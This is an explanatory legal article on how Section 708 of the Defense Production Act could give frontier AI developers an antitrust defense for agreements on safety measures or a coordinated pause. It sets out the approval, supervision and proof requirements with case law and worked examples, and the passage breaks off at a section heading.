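# Defense Production Act voluntary agreements as an antitrust defense for AI firms

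## Antitrust law, the Defense Production Act and agreements among competitors

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the U.S. President powers over domestic industry in the interest of national defense. Most of the Act concerns government orders and funding, but Section 708 allows competing firms to make agreements under federal supervision. It also gives them a defense if anyone later sues or prosecutes them under antitrust law for what they did within the agreement. Oil companies, shipping lines and suppliers of medical goods have all worked under Section 708. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, may now have a use for it too. In September 2026, several of them sought antitrust relief so that they could agree on safety measures or on slowing development.

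### What antitrust law forbids

The main American law on agreements between competitors is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Section 1 applies only where there is an agreement. A company that decides by itself to close a factory or shelve a product does not violate it, even if its customers lose out, but two rivals that agree to do the same may well violate it.

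Taken literally, the Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade would outlaw ordinary business, since a contract to sell wheat to one buyer restrains the seller from selling it to another. The Supreme Court therefore held in 1911, in the case that broke up Standard Oil, that the Act bans only unreasonable restraints. Courts now have two main ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Courts usually judge such agreements under the rule of reason. *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020), a briefing by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes this as a balancing test of whether an agreement, given all the circumstances, helps or harms competition. In practice, the plaintiff has to show real harm to competition, the defendants respond by showing some benefit to it, and the plaintiff may reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought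 the same benefit. Such cases take years and require a lot of expert economic analysis, and defendants win most of them.

Other agreements are illegal per se, so a court condemns them without examining their purpose or effect. The standard examples are "naked" price fixing and market division between rivals, where "naked" means that the agreement does nothing except suppress competition. Defendants can't escape liability by showing that their prices were fair, their market share was small or their intentions were good. A lawyer advising on an agreement between competitors will first want to know which test a court would apply, because the test often decides the case.

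### Who can sue, and for how much

Several parties can enforce these rules, and none of them can waive the others' claims. The Justice Department can ask a court to stop an agreement. It can also prosecute, because a violation of Section 1 is a felony, punishable by a fine of up to $100 million for a company, and by a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison for an individual. By long practice, the department prosecutes only agreements that are illegal per se. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has only civil powers. It enforces its own statute, which bans unfair methods of competition, and courts treat a violation of the Sherman Act as a violation of that ban.

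State attorneys general can sue in federal court on behalf of their residents, and nearly every state also has its own antitrust law. Federal enforcement discretion does not bind them, as Felstead points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), so a state may still sue a company even if federal enforcers have decided not to.

Private plaintiffs can cost a company more than any of these. Anyone who loses business or property through an antitrust violation can sue for treble damages (three times the actual loss) plus attorney's fees. Customers often sue together in a class action. Cartel members are also jointly and severally liable, so each owes the whole sum.

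Suppose five manufacturers agree to hold back supply, and the price of their product rises from $100 to $110. Over the next year they together sell 10 million units, so buyers overpay by $100 million. The smallest firm made a tenth of the sales and took in $10 million of the overcharge. Trebling the buyers' loss produces a judgment of $300 million, and the buyers may collect all of it from the smallest firm, even though the judgment is thirty times what that firm gained.

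The Supreme Court decided in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that an antitrust defendant has no right to make its fellow conspirators contribute to the damages. If the other four firms settle early for a total of $60 million, the court subtracts that amount from the trebled figure, and the firm that held out owes the remaining $240 million. Defendants therefore hurry to settle, even with a decent case. For the same reason, a small company that signs an agreement with much larger ones takes on a risk that grows with the larger companies' sales.

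### Output limits and the safety argument

When competitors agree to limit output, buyers bid up the price of the smaller supply, even if the sellers never discuss price. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), major oil companies had organized purchases of surplus gasoline from independent refiners in the Midwest to keep it from lowering market prices. The Supreme Court treated the scheme as price fixing, which is illegal per se, and reinstated the companies' criminal convictions.

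The Court later wrote in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football, that courts ordinarily condemn both price fixing and output limits per se. It applied the rule of reason in that case because college sports cannot exist unless the competing teams agree on some things, but it still found the television limits unlawful. An agreement to keep products off the market would have difficulty qualifying for the rule of reason on the same grounds, since it does not create anything new to sell.

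For AI firms, the obvious worry is a coordinated pause, in which developers agree to slow or stop developing or releasing certain models under shared conditions. In form, this is an agreement among competitors to limit output. Felstead points out that a pause works only if the firms commit to it, notify each other, verify compliance and punish defectors, and that each of these features helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A lab that pauses alone avoids this problem, but its rivals move ahead.

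The leading case against defending the limit on safety grounds is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would push engineers into cheap and hasty work and so endanger public health and safety. The Supreme Court rejected this defense without deciding whether the danger was real. Under the rule of reason, a defendant may argue that a restraint helps competition but not that competition itself is harmful, because Congress decided otherwise when it passed the Sherman Act. The Court added that such arguments should be made to Congress, which can exempt particular industries.

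Felstead thinks a case involving frontier AI might come out differently, since the possible harms are catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. A court might then look more favorably on a pause triggered by test results and supervised by outside monitors. But the distinction is weaker than it looks, because a bridge collapse also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the engineers' society still lost. A company's lawyers also have to give their advice before any court has ruled, and the company risks treble damages if they are wrong.

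### The Defense Production Act and its three live titles

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023), Congress modeled it on two wartime statutes from 1941 and 1942 that had given the executive branch broad control over industry. Four of the Act's seven titles, which covered the requisition of property, wage and price controls, labor disputes, and consumer and real estate credit, lapsed in 1953, and Titles I, III and VII remain.

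Title I, on priorities and allocations, is the compulsory part. The government can require a company to accept its order and fill it before anyone else's. The Defense Department puts a priority rating into virtually all of its eligible contracts. Orders rated "DX" take priority over those rated "DO", and both take priority over unrated orders. Other departments used the power less until the COVID-19 pandemic, when agencies drew on Title I at least 73 times between March 2020 and September 2021. The title also allows the President to allocate materials, services and facilities, which means controlling their distribution across the economy. Section 707 separately shields a company from liability for complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

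Title III allows the President to expand productive capacity by offering loans, loan guarantees, purchases and promises to purchase, and by having equipment installed in private plants. In September 2023, for example, the Defense Department made a $90 million agreement with the Albemarle Corporation to expand lithium mining in the United States.

Title VII contains the Act's general provisions, including Section 708. It defines the Act's terms, including "national defense", which extends well beyond the armed forces. It also lets the government demand information from industry and keep a reserve of executives for emergency service. The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, a bill before Congress, would renumber Title III as Title II and Title VII as Title III. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, but as of August the Senate had no companion bill, according to the Congressional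 Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. The latest extension moved the expiration date from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). It was part of a stopgap spending law that passed both chambers by wide margins (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). Congress had still not agreed on a successor to that law on November 30, when Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, described another short extension as the most likely outcome.

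The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists Section 708 among the few provisions exempt from the Act's expiry clause. The section that defines "national defense" is not on that list, so if the Act lapsed, Section 708 would remain in force without the definition of its central term.

### What Section 708 adds

Without Section 708, competitors who want to cooperate for a public purpose can get only partial assurance that they won't face antitrust suits. They can ask the Justice Department for a business review, which gives the department's view of a proposed arrangement. They could also consult joint guidelines from the department and the FTC on collaboration among competitors until the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. Neither a review nor a guideline stops a state or a private plaintiff from suing.

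Informal encouragement from officials is an even weaker defense. The oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* argued that the government had known about their gasoline purchases and gone along with them. The Court answered that Congress had set a specific procedure for obtaining immunity, and that an official's tacit approval could not replace it.

Under Section 708, the President, or an official with delegated power, first finds that current conditions may directly threaten the national defense or the programs that prepare for it, and then brings companies together to draw up a voluntary agreement. The participants may also adopt a plan of action, which is a documented method for carrying out the agreement. The government must approve the agreement and supervise it throughout. Participants get a defense against civil and criminal cases under the federal antitrust laws and similar state laws. Unlike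 Title I, which relies on orders, and Title III, which relies on payments, Section 708 removes a legal risk that might keep willing companies from cooperating, and no company has to join.

### Exemption, immunity or defense

Writers on the subject use these words loosely. The FTC's page on the provision, for example, calls it a "limited antitrust exemption". But the differences are real, and they are clearest in a lawsuit. For example, four suppliers might meet and agree on how to share out a scarce component, and a customer who received none might sue them.

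If the law contains an exemption, the conduct falls outside the antitrust statutes and the customer has no claim to bring. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 works this way for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Such an exchange "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws", in the words that Felstead quotes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026). (That statute, unlike Section 708, does expire on December 11 unless Congress extends it again.)

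An immunity protects companies from antitrust liability even when the antitrust statutes cover their conduct. The original 1950 version of Section 708 granted immunity for any act or omission that the President had requested under a voluntary agreement, so the four suppliers would have needed to show little more than the request.

Congress replaced that immunity with a defense in 1975. A customer can still sue, and the suppliers must raise the defense and prove each of its elements. The Congressional Research Service lists three: that they complied fully with the Act and its regulations, that they acted in accordance with the terms of the agreement, and that they did not act for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws. A supplier that fails to prove any one of them is exposed to treble damages and joint liability for the whole group's sales, as it would be without Section 708. Even a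 supplier that succeeds may have to go through much of a lawsuit first.

Some statutes, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offer less protection than any of these. The Act guarantees the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and can limit damages to the actual loss. In the example of the five manufacturers, that limit would cut the judgment from $300 million to $100 million, but the five could not have used the Act because it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress amend it to cover restrictions with a demonstrable link to reducing risk.

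The same exclusion is an obstacle to a coordinated pause, which is one reason AI developers might look to Section 708. An approved agreement would give them a defense against prosecutors, state antitrust enforcers and private plaintiffs, while a favorable letter from the Justice Department would not. Section 708 is also already law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators tried to add an exemption to this year's defense bill, but that exemption would need a new act of Congress.

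## How an agreement is proposed, approved and supervised

The procedure for making a voluntary agreement is in 50 U.S.C. 4558. Congress wrote most of it in 1975, when it removed the broad immunity that oil companies had relied on. Subsection (a) makes the Section 708 defense, found in subsection (j), the only protection from antitrust law in the Defense Production Act. The defense covers only agreements that the President initiated and officials approved in accordance with the rest of the section.

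Officials carry out most of the required steps, and section 708 sets no penalty for an official who skips one. The companies bear the risk, because a court may find years later that a skipped step meant they never had an antitrust defense.

### The direct-threat finding

Under Section 708(c)(1), the President must first find that conditions exist "which may pose a direct threat to ..." or to its preparedness programs. The President may then consult industry, finance, agriculture, labor and other interests about making an agreement.

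The finding is not hard to make, because the conditions only have to be ones that "may" pose a threat, and the President doesn't need a war or a declared emergency. The section also doesn't require the President to publish the finding or put it in any particular form. When the Energy Department prepared to bring nuclear companies together in 2025, it cited no separate finding. The preamble to its rules, *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025), says the President "effectively made such a finding" by signing Executive Order 14302, which described the country's dependence on foreign uranium and other dangers to its energy supply.

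A plaintiff could object that an order about a weak industry is not a finding of direct threat, but courts rarely second-guess a President on national defense. The plaintiff would have a much better argument if nobody had made a finding, since the government's power to convene companies under Section 708 depends on one.

In 2009, Congress also broadened the permitted purpose of an agreement. Until then, an agreement had to serve national defense through preparedness programs and through expanding production beyond essential civilian needs. Now it only has to "help provide for the national defense". An agreement to hold something back, such as a coordinated pause, would have been hard to fit within the older wording.

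### Who may act for the President

Presidents delegate the running of these agreements, and subsection (c)(2) lets them delegate only to officials whom the Senate has confirmed. Congress can therefore hold a known official accountable for each agreement. A White House aide whose post needs no Senate vote, such as the national security adviser, cannot sponsor one. Companies that cooperated on such an aide's word would be relying on the kind of informal approval that did not protect the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*.

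The standing delegation is in Executive Order 13603, *National Defense Resources Preparedness* (2012). Section 401 delegates the President's powers under subsections (c) and (d) to the heads of agencies "otherwise delegated authority under this order". It doesn't name those agencies, so they have to be identified from the rest of the order.

Section 201 of the order divides the Title I power over priorities and allocations among six departments. Agriculture has food, Energy has energy, Health and Human Services has health resources, Transportation has civil transportation, Defense has water, and Commerce has "all other materials, services, and facilities". Part III gives lending and purchasing powers to those six and to a longer list of agencies that buy for national defense, including Homeland Security, Justice, State, Interior, NASA and the CIA.

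The Secretary of Commerce holds the delegated power to sponsor a voluntary agreement. Commerce is the natural sponsor for an agreement among AI developers because no other department has computing or software as its assigned field. But section 401 does not confine each department to its own field, so the Defense or Homeland Security Department could argue that it holds the same power.

Two orders in 2026 changed some delegations under the Act but left this arrangement in place. In March, the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) let the Energy Department share a power over domestic energy supplies that Commerce had held. A second White House order with the same title added the Interior Department alongside Energy in September. The changes listed in *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026),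 a report by the news site Fingerlakes1.com, all concern energy, and none affects section 401.

### Clearance before anyone contacts the companies

Subsection (c)(2) requires an official with delegated power to consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before consulting anyone in industry. The official must also obtain the Attorney General's approval to hold the industry consultations, and the Attorney General must consult the FTC before giving it.

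The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026) confirms that a standing regulation delegates all the Attorney General's functions under Section 708 to the head of the department's Antitrust Division.

The early veto matters because competitors can do harm just by talking. Once rivals know each other's production plans, they can't forget them, even if the government later rejects the agreement. Both requirements are conditions of the delegation, so an official who phones the companies on the third day acts without delegated power, and any companies that respond have had an unprotected conversation with their competitors.

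These conditions apply only to delegates. A President could personally meet with the companies without the ten-day wait, but a delegated official would still have to certify the resulting agreement.

Subsection (c)(3) contains a narrow emergency exception. If an event "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure", the President may personally determine that a specific agreement is necessary to meet the resulting defense needs. The sponsoring official may then skip the ten-day consultation, and the government may publish the necessary rules and meeting notices as soon as practicable. The official still needs the Attorney General's approval to approach industry, and the exception applies only to damage that has already happened, not to forecast damage.

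### The sponsoring agency's rules

Subsection (e) requires the sponsoring agency to have published rules for developing and carrying out agreements. The Attorney General must approve the rules after consulting the FTC chair. The agency must give notice of the proposed rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices, and publish the final rules at least 30 days before they take effect. Anyone with an interest may petition to change them.

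Section 709 of the Act adds a comment period of at least 30 days and requires the agency to answer the comments in writing. These requirements stop an agency from inventing a procedure to suit one group of companies, and they give customers and smaller rivals a chance to object before any deal exists. If an agency convened companies without rules, a plaintiff could argue that nobody had approved their agreement "in accordance with this section", and the companies would have no regulations to show they had complied with.

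Section 709 lets an agency postpone the comment period for temporary rules when urgent and compelling circumstances make prior comment impracticable. The Energy Department used this waiver in August 2025, citing the national energy emergency the President had declared in January and arguing that its rules only repeated procedures already in the statute. It published the rules on August 25 and allowed 30 days for comment, which ran alongside the 30-day delay that subsection (e) requires before rules take effect. Both periods ended on September 24, so the rules took effect on the day comments were due, before the department could have answered them.

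The department promised to address the comments in a final rule. In June 2026, the government's online edition of federal regulations still carried the August 2025 text.

The waiver that the Energy Department used may not always be available, because Section 709, unlike Section 708, expires with most of the Act. If Congress let the Act lapse, an agency writing new rules would still have to satisfy Section 708(e) but could not use the waiver.

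An agency can avoid much of this work by adopting existing rules. Section 403 of Executive Order 13603 directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to write general rules and allows other agencies to adopt them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, already has such rules, and the Energy Department notes that Commerce was among the departments that concurred in them in 1981.

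The Energy Department wrote its own rules instead of adopting Homeland Security's. It cited section 403 as authority, although that section provides only for adopting Homeland Security's rules. Subsection (e) is better authority, since it assigns the rulemaking to the officials who hold the delegated power. Writing new rules also took time, and they came into force almost four months after the President's nuclear order appeared in the Federal Register on May 29, 2025.

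### Development meetings

Companies draft the agreement at meetings that the government calls. Under subsection (e)(3), the sponsor or a delegate chairs each one, and the Attorney General and the FTC chair must attend or send someone. The sponsor must publish the meeting's time, place and nature in the Federal Register at least seven days ahead. Interested persons may attend and submit written views, whether or not they are allowed to speak.

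The public can get as little as eight days' notice of a meeting. The Department of Energy's notice of a public meeting (2025) appeared on October 15, and PolicyRisk's *DOE Hosts Nuclear Rally Under Defense Act Emergency Powers* (2025) gives the meeting date as October 23.

Someone must make a full verbatim transcript of the meeting, and the chair must send it to the Attorney General and the FTC. The chair also sends any resulting agreement to both of them and to Congress. With antitrust enforcers present and every word recorded, competitors have little opportunity to turn the discussion to prices or customers. The transcript can also help an honest participant, because it gives a court evidence of what the companies were trying to do. Companies that settle the real terms privately have no such record and would have trouble showing that they complied with the section, as the defense requires.

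The sponsor may close a meeting to the public after finding that the subject falls under 5 U.S.C. 552b(c). That provision lists ten grounds on which federal commissions may meet in private, including classified information and trade secrets. The antitrust officials must still attend a closed meeting, and the chair must still keep a transcript.

Afterward, the government may withhold material in the transcript or the agreement only if it is classified, protected by another statute, or a trade secret or confidential commercial information.

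Outsiders can challenge this secrecy directly under subsection (m), which allows the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to stop an improper closure or order the release of records. The judge decides the matter afresh and may read the disputed records in private, and the government must justify withholding them. Few of the other steps give outsiders a remedy of their own. A customer who thinks the sponsor ignored one of those steps would usually have to raise the point in an antitrust suit against the companies.

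Subsection (d) also allows the sponsor to set up advisory committees. A federal employee must chair each committee, and its members must include representatives of the public. Federal advisory committee law applies to these committees, but subsection (n) exempts consultations with industry and work done under an approved agreement. Without that exemption, a plaintiff might argue that a group of executives who met regularly with officials was an advisory committee and had broken that law.

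### Certification and the Attorney General's finding

Under subsection (f)(1), even a fully drafted agreement "may not become effective unless and until" the sponsor and the Attorney General have each acted.

The sponsor must approve the agreement, certify in writing that it is necessary for the national defense purpose in subsection (c)(1), and submit a copy to Congress. The certification makes one official answerable for the claim of necessity. Congress doesn't vote on the agreement, and there is no waiting period for it to review the agreement, but its committees can question the sponsor or cause political trouble before the companies have done much under the agreement.

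The Attorney General's finding is harder to obtain, at least formally. The Attorney General must consult the FTC chair, who has no veto, and then find that the agreement's purpose "may not reasonably be achieved" by an agreement that harms competition less, or without any agreement. The Attorney General must make the finding in writing and publish it in the Federal Register.

Suppose the sponsor proposes that five manufacturers show each other their production schedules so that they can spot a coming shortage. If it would work about as well for each company to send its schedule to the government and for officials to publish the total, the Attorney General could not properly approve the proposal. Under this test, the sponsor has to explain why rivals need to deal with one another at all.

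The published finding may reveal little of this reasoning. The Justice Department's April 2026 notice clearing a revised agreement on nuclear fuel describes the agreement's purpose and committees, repeats the statutory test, and says the agreement meets it. The notice does not identify any less restrictive alternative that the Antitrust Division considered. The division's lawyers may have considered several and pressed for changes in private, but the notice does not show whether they did.

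An agreement cannot take effect before publication. In that case, the division issued its finding by letter on April 17, and the notice appeared on April 23. A company that started work under the revised terms between those dates would have acted before they were in force.

### Plans of action

Many voluntary agreements set out only their purpose, their members and how those members will work together, and leave the details to plans of action. For example, an agreement might commit medical suppliers to cooperate in shortages, and a plan of action would then name a particular drug and specify which companies report their stocks.

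Under subsection (f)(1), the sponsor must certify each plan separately, the Attorney General must make a separate finding for it, and Congress must receive a copy. The Attorney General can therefore approve a broad agreement without approving everything participants later do under it. If companies carry out a plan before it is approved, the plan does not protect them, and they have to argue that the original agreement already covered their conduct. The broader and vaguer the agreement is, the less certain they can be that a judge will accept that argument.

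### Supervision of a working agreement

After approval, subsection (g) requires the Attorney General and the FTC chair to monitor every agreement and plan. They must check that each one still serves its defense purpose, that the participants follow the rules and the agreed terms, and that it harms competition as little as possible.

Subsection (h) lists what the sponsoring agency's rules must contain so that officials can do this. A regular federal employee, not a temporary consultant, must attend each meeting held to carry out the agreement. Participants must give the sponsor and the antitrust agencies advance notice of meetings. They must also keep records and agree in writing to open them for inspection. FEMA's rules, in the eCFR's *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950* (1981), require participants to keep these records for five years. The records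 include a participant's communications about the agreement with any other member of its industry, so a large company would have to preserve a great many emails.

The participants must also be "reasonably representative" of their industry or the relevant part of it. Otherwise, a few dominant companies could write terms that suit themselves and harm smaller rivals.

FEMA's rules also require the sponsor to initiate each meeting or approve it in advance, and to send the antitrust agencies an agenda. The usual meeting rules don't apply when a single company meets the sponsor only to exchange information, as long as the antitrust agencies and FEMA promptly receive a copy of the information. A company can therefore report a sensitive problem to the government without its competitors present.

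The sponsor and the Attorney General must each report to Congress and the President at least once a year. The Attorney General's report covers threats to competition, including damage to small business and undue concentration of economic power. The FTC studies the agreements separately.

Companies can lose the antitrust defense through lax government supervision, just as they can through a missing approval. Subsection (j)(2) withdraws the defense unless the President or a designee "authorized and actively supervised" the agreement. Participants therefore depend on an agency to do its job well over several years, since they can insist that an official attend meetings but can't make that official pay attention.

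### Expiry, renewal and termination

Under subsection (f)(2), an agreement or plan expires five years after it takes effect. To extend it for another five, the sponsor must again certify that it is necessary and the Attorney General must repeat the finding. Both must do so immediately before the expiry date and publish the results in the Federal Register. The limit was two years until Congress lengthened it in 2009. Repeating the test makes it harder for companies to keep cooperating after the original danger has passed. If officials miss the date, the protection ends, even if the companies keep meeting.

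The Attorney General or the sponsor may terminate or modify an agreement at any time, after consulting the other and the FTC chair. Termination removes the defense only for what participants do afterward. A company may leave at any time by writing to the sponsor.

### FEMA's rules and the Energy Department's

The Energy Department's rule, *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (eCFR, 2025), copies much of its text from FEMA's older rules but differs from them on who is in charge and what companies must do.

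| | FEMA's rules, 44 CFR part 332 | Energy Department's rules, 10 CFR part 821 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | January 1981 | August 2025 |
| Industries | Any | Domestic nuclear energy companies |
| FEMA's part | Directs the sponsor and must approve its certification | None |
| Plans of action | Not mentioned | Covered |
| Who tells the antitrust agencies about development meetings | The sponsor | The participating companies |
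| Notice to Congress before meetings to carry out an agreement | Not mentioned | Required |
| Grounds for closing a meeting | Classified material, material protected by statute, confidential business information | Any of the ten grounds in 5 U.S.C. 552b(c) |

FEMA's rules are older than the current statute. In 1991, Congress added plans of action and a requirement that it be notified of meetings. The rules contain neither, and they still describe the purpose of agreements in the production-focused language that Congress dropped in 2009. An agency that adopts these rules must fill the gaps from the statute. If it follows only the rules, it may hold a series of meetings without the notice to Congress that subsection (h)(11) calls for, which may give a plaintiff an argument against the antitrust defense.

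The Energy Department's rules corrected those omissions, but they also require the participants themselves to give the department and the antitrust agencies written notice of each development meeting. A company must comply with the regulations to keep its antitrust defense, so forgetting to send a notice could count against it. Under FEMA's rules, the sponsor would be responsible for that mistake.

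The two sets of rules also differ on when officials can close a meeting. One of the ten grounds in section 552b(c) allows closure when early disclosure would seriously frustrate a planned government action. The Energy Department could use that ground, but a sponsor bound by FEMA's rules could not.

Commerce could not use the Energy Department's rules for an agreement among AI developers, because those rules cover only nuclear companies. It could adopt FEMA's rules and work under the FEMA Administrator's direction, or write its own and wait at least 30 days for them to take effect.

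## What the defense covers and how it is lost

Subsection (j) of Section 708 sets the terms of the defense, and subsection (a) rules out any other antitrust protection under the Defense Production Act.

Subsection (a) matters most for Section 707, which protects companies that comply with government orders. Its wording in the U.S. Code is broad, covering any act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with a rule or order. If the Attorney General refused to approve an agreement, an agency might instead order each company to follow the same terms. Because of subsection (a), the companies probably couldn't use Section 707 as a defense against an antitrust suit. They would have to argue that each had obeyed the government separately and that they had never agreed with one another.

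### Laws and actions covered

The defense applies to civil and criminal cases under the federal antitrust laws. These are chiefly the Sherman Act, the Clayton Act (which covers mergers and private damages suits, among other things) and the part of the FTC Act that bans unfair methods of competition. The defense also applies to cases under "any similar law of any State". Any person can raise it, so an executive charged with a crime has the same defense as the company.

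The defense covers actions a company takes to develop or carry out an agreement or plan of action. The President or a delegate must have initiated the agreement. Competitors who draft terms privately and then bring them to an agency would have trouble defending the drafting sessions, even if the agency later adopted the terms unchanged.

It is less clear whether companies keep the defense when talks fail. Paragraph (1) of subsection (j) protects the development of an agreement without requiring anyone to approve the result, so companies should still have a defense if the Attorney General turns down their draft. But paragraph (2) withholds the defense unless the government "authorized and actively supervised" the agreement, with no exception for development. A plaintiff could argue that nobody authorized an agreement that never took effect. The companies would answer that the sponsor authorized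 and chaired the talks. The companies have the better argument, because they must decide whether to attend before anyone knows how the talks will end.

The defense probably covers an agreement to withhold a product, such as a coordinated pause, but a 1991 change in wording leaves room for dispute. The 1975 version covered "any act or omission to act", while the current version covers only "any action taken". A customer might therefore argue that a company that withholds a product has not taken any action. That argument should fail because an antitrust plaintiff sues over the agreement to withhold, and making an agreement is an action. Under subsection (h)(9), the protection also stops covering any "act or omission" once an agreement ends, which would be odd if it had never covered omissions. A careful drafter would still describe each restriction in a plan as a step that participants take.

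### What a company has to prove

In a civil case, a company ordinarily meets its burden of proof under paragraph (3) by showing that each element is more likely true than not. The elements depend on whether the company was helping to develop an agreement or carrying one out.

| What the company must show | Developing an agreement or plan | Carrying one out |
|---|---|---|
| The President or a delegate initiated the agreement | Yes | Yes |
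| Officials approved the agreement, and the plan if the company relies on one | No | Yes |
| The company complied with Section 708 and the regulations | Yes | Yes |
| The company followed the terms of the agreement or plan | Yes, as far as terms exist | Yes |
| The approved agreement or plan specified the action or included it in its scope | No | Yes |
| The government authorized and actively supervised the agreement or plan | Yes, though the meaning is unclear if talks fail | Yes |

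No published court decision appears to have applied the defense in its present form, which dates from 1991. Lawyers therefore have to work from the statute's text and from similar rules elsewhere in antitrust law.

The compliance requirements apply to "such person", meaning whoever raises the defense. If one participant destroys its records or breaks the agreement's terms, the others should keep their protection. But an official's failure to approve or supervise the agreement would hurt every participant's defense.

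The statute doesn't make clear whether a small lapse is enough to lose the defense. The 1975 version required a company to have "fully complied" with the section and its rules. Congress dropped "fully" in 1991, although the Congressional Research Service still used the word in describing the defense in 2020. A company that sent one notice late could point to the change, but the removal of one word is weak evidence that Congress meant to excuse small lapses.

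Companies can't safely rely on the wording of the agreement alone. Under FEMA's rules in the eCFR, any term that conflicts with the rules is void, and every agreement implicitly contains the substantive provisions the rules require. Members who met without a federal employee present would break the rules even if their agreement allowed it.

A company carrying out an agreement must also show that its action was within the approved scope. FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020), which covered medical supplies in a pandemic, left participants' specific duties to plans of action, each of which was to "endeavor to clearly identify" the conduct that the defense would cover. But the agreement's list of objectives for these plans ended with any other activity that FEMA determined was necessary and directed. A participant could have relied on that clause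 if it had a written instruction from FEMA, but not if it had acted on its own idea of what the pandemic required.

To protect its work under a plan, a company had to sign both FEMA's main agreement and a separate commitment to that plan. The Justice Department's April 2026 notice on nuclear fuel (Federal Register, 2026) likewise describes the defense as available to participants acting within the scope of an agreement "and plan of action". The statute has "or" where the notice has "and", which leaves some room for a company to rely on the agreement alone.

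Section 708 doesn't define "active supervision." The Supreme Court uses the phrase in cases where private companies claim protection from antitrust law because a state approved their conduct. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), it held that state officials must have and exercise the power to review particular anticompetitive acts and reject those that do not fit state policy. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), it found the supervision inadequate in two states where officials had at most checked the arithmetic in insurers' rates, which took effect unless the officials objected.

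If courts apply this test to Section 708, an official who sits silently through the meetings won't be enough. On paper, FEMA's agreement would do well, because FEMA kept the authority to make decisions about what participants did under it. Justice Department and FTC representatives who saw an antitrust problem had to warn the committee promptly. FEMA could also ask the Justice Department whether the defense covered a particular action. A favorable opinion would not bind a court, but it would help a company show that officials had reviewed the action.

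### Conduct meant to violate the antitrust laws

Even if a company proves every element, it loses the defense if its opponent shows that the company acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws". Under paragraph (4), the plaintiff or prosecutor must prove this purpose, although the Congressional Research Service lists its absence among the things the company must prove.

Until 1991, companies had to prove that they had acted in good faith, which a House report called a "vague and unreasonably difficult requirement" (quoted in Toto, Sigillito and Gidley, 2020, *A Novel Antitrust Defense for COVID-19 Agreements*). Congress then shifted that burden, under a heading about "restoring antitrust immunity" for emergency actions. The heading exaggerates, since the amended text still provides only a defense.

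The exception can't apply merely because participants know that their conduct would ordinarily be illegal. That is why they joined the agreement, and the defense would be worthless if their knowledge defeated it. Toto and colleagues, antitrust lawyers at White & Case, suggest that the exception covers only actions taken solely to violate the law and outside the approved agreement. But "solely" isn't in the statute, and a company carrying out an agreement already has no defense for actions outside the agreement's scope. On their reading, the exception would therefore matter only while companies were developing an agreement.

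The exception makes more sense as a rule against using permitted conduct as cover for antitrust violations. For example, a manufacturer might report accurate stock figures on the agreed form but time the reports to signal to rivals when to raise prices. The reports would fall within the plan's scope, so a plaintiff would need paragraph (4) to defeat the defense.

### Stock levels at a meeting, prices at dinner

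Suppose two glove manufacturers join an approved agreement on medical supplies. Under a plan of action that both have signed, they attend a weekly meeting chaired by the sponsor and tell each other how many gloves they have in stock. After one of these meetings, they have dinner together and agree to raise their prices by 10 percent. A hospital finds out and sues them over both conversations.

The defense covers the exchange of stock levels because the plan specified it, the sponsor called and supervised the meeting, and the companies kept the required records. But the companies need clear authority for the exchange. Under FEMA's 2020 agreement, participants generally sent sensitive data to FEMA, which would combine and anonymize it before passing it on. FEMA was to request a direct exchange between companies only when necessary, and under close supervision.

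The defense does not cover the dinner, because the plan did not authorize any discussion of prices and no official had approved or attended the meeting. The hospital doesn't need to prove an unlawful purpose, because the companies can't prove the elements of the defense. An agreement between rivals to raise prices is illegal per se, so the Justice Department could also prosecute both companies and the executives who made the deal.

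The dinner's effect on the defense for the morning meeting is less clear. Under paragraph (2), the defense is available "to the extent that" an action was within the agreement's scope, so a court should be able to judge the two conversations separately. But the hospital will argue that the manufacturers exchanged stock figures to work out how much they could charge. If the jury believes this, paragraph (4) removes the defense for the meeting as well.

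Small changes to the facts can change the result:

| What happens instead | Does the defense apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturers discuss only stock levels at dinner | Probably not | Under FEMA's rules, the sponsor must initiate or approve the meeting and a federal employee must attend |
| They agree on prices at the official meeting and no official objects | No | An official's silence does not widen the scope of the plan |
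| A third manufacturer shares its stock levels at the meeting but skips the dinner | Yes, for the stock levels | Each company's compliance is its own, and the hospital would have to prove that the third one joined the price agreement |
| The Attorney General has not yet approved the plan when they start the weekly exchanges | Probably not | The companies are already carrying out the plan, and the protection for developing it does not extend that far |

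### When the protection stops

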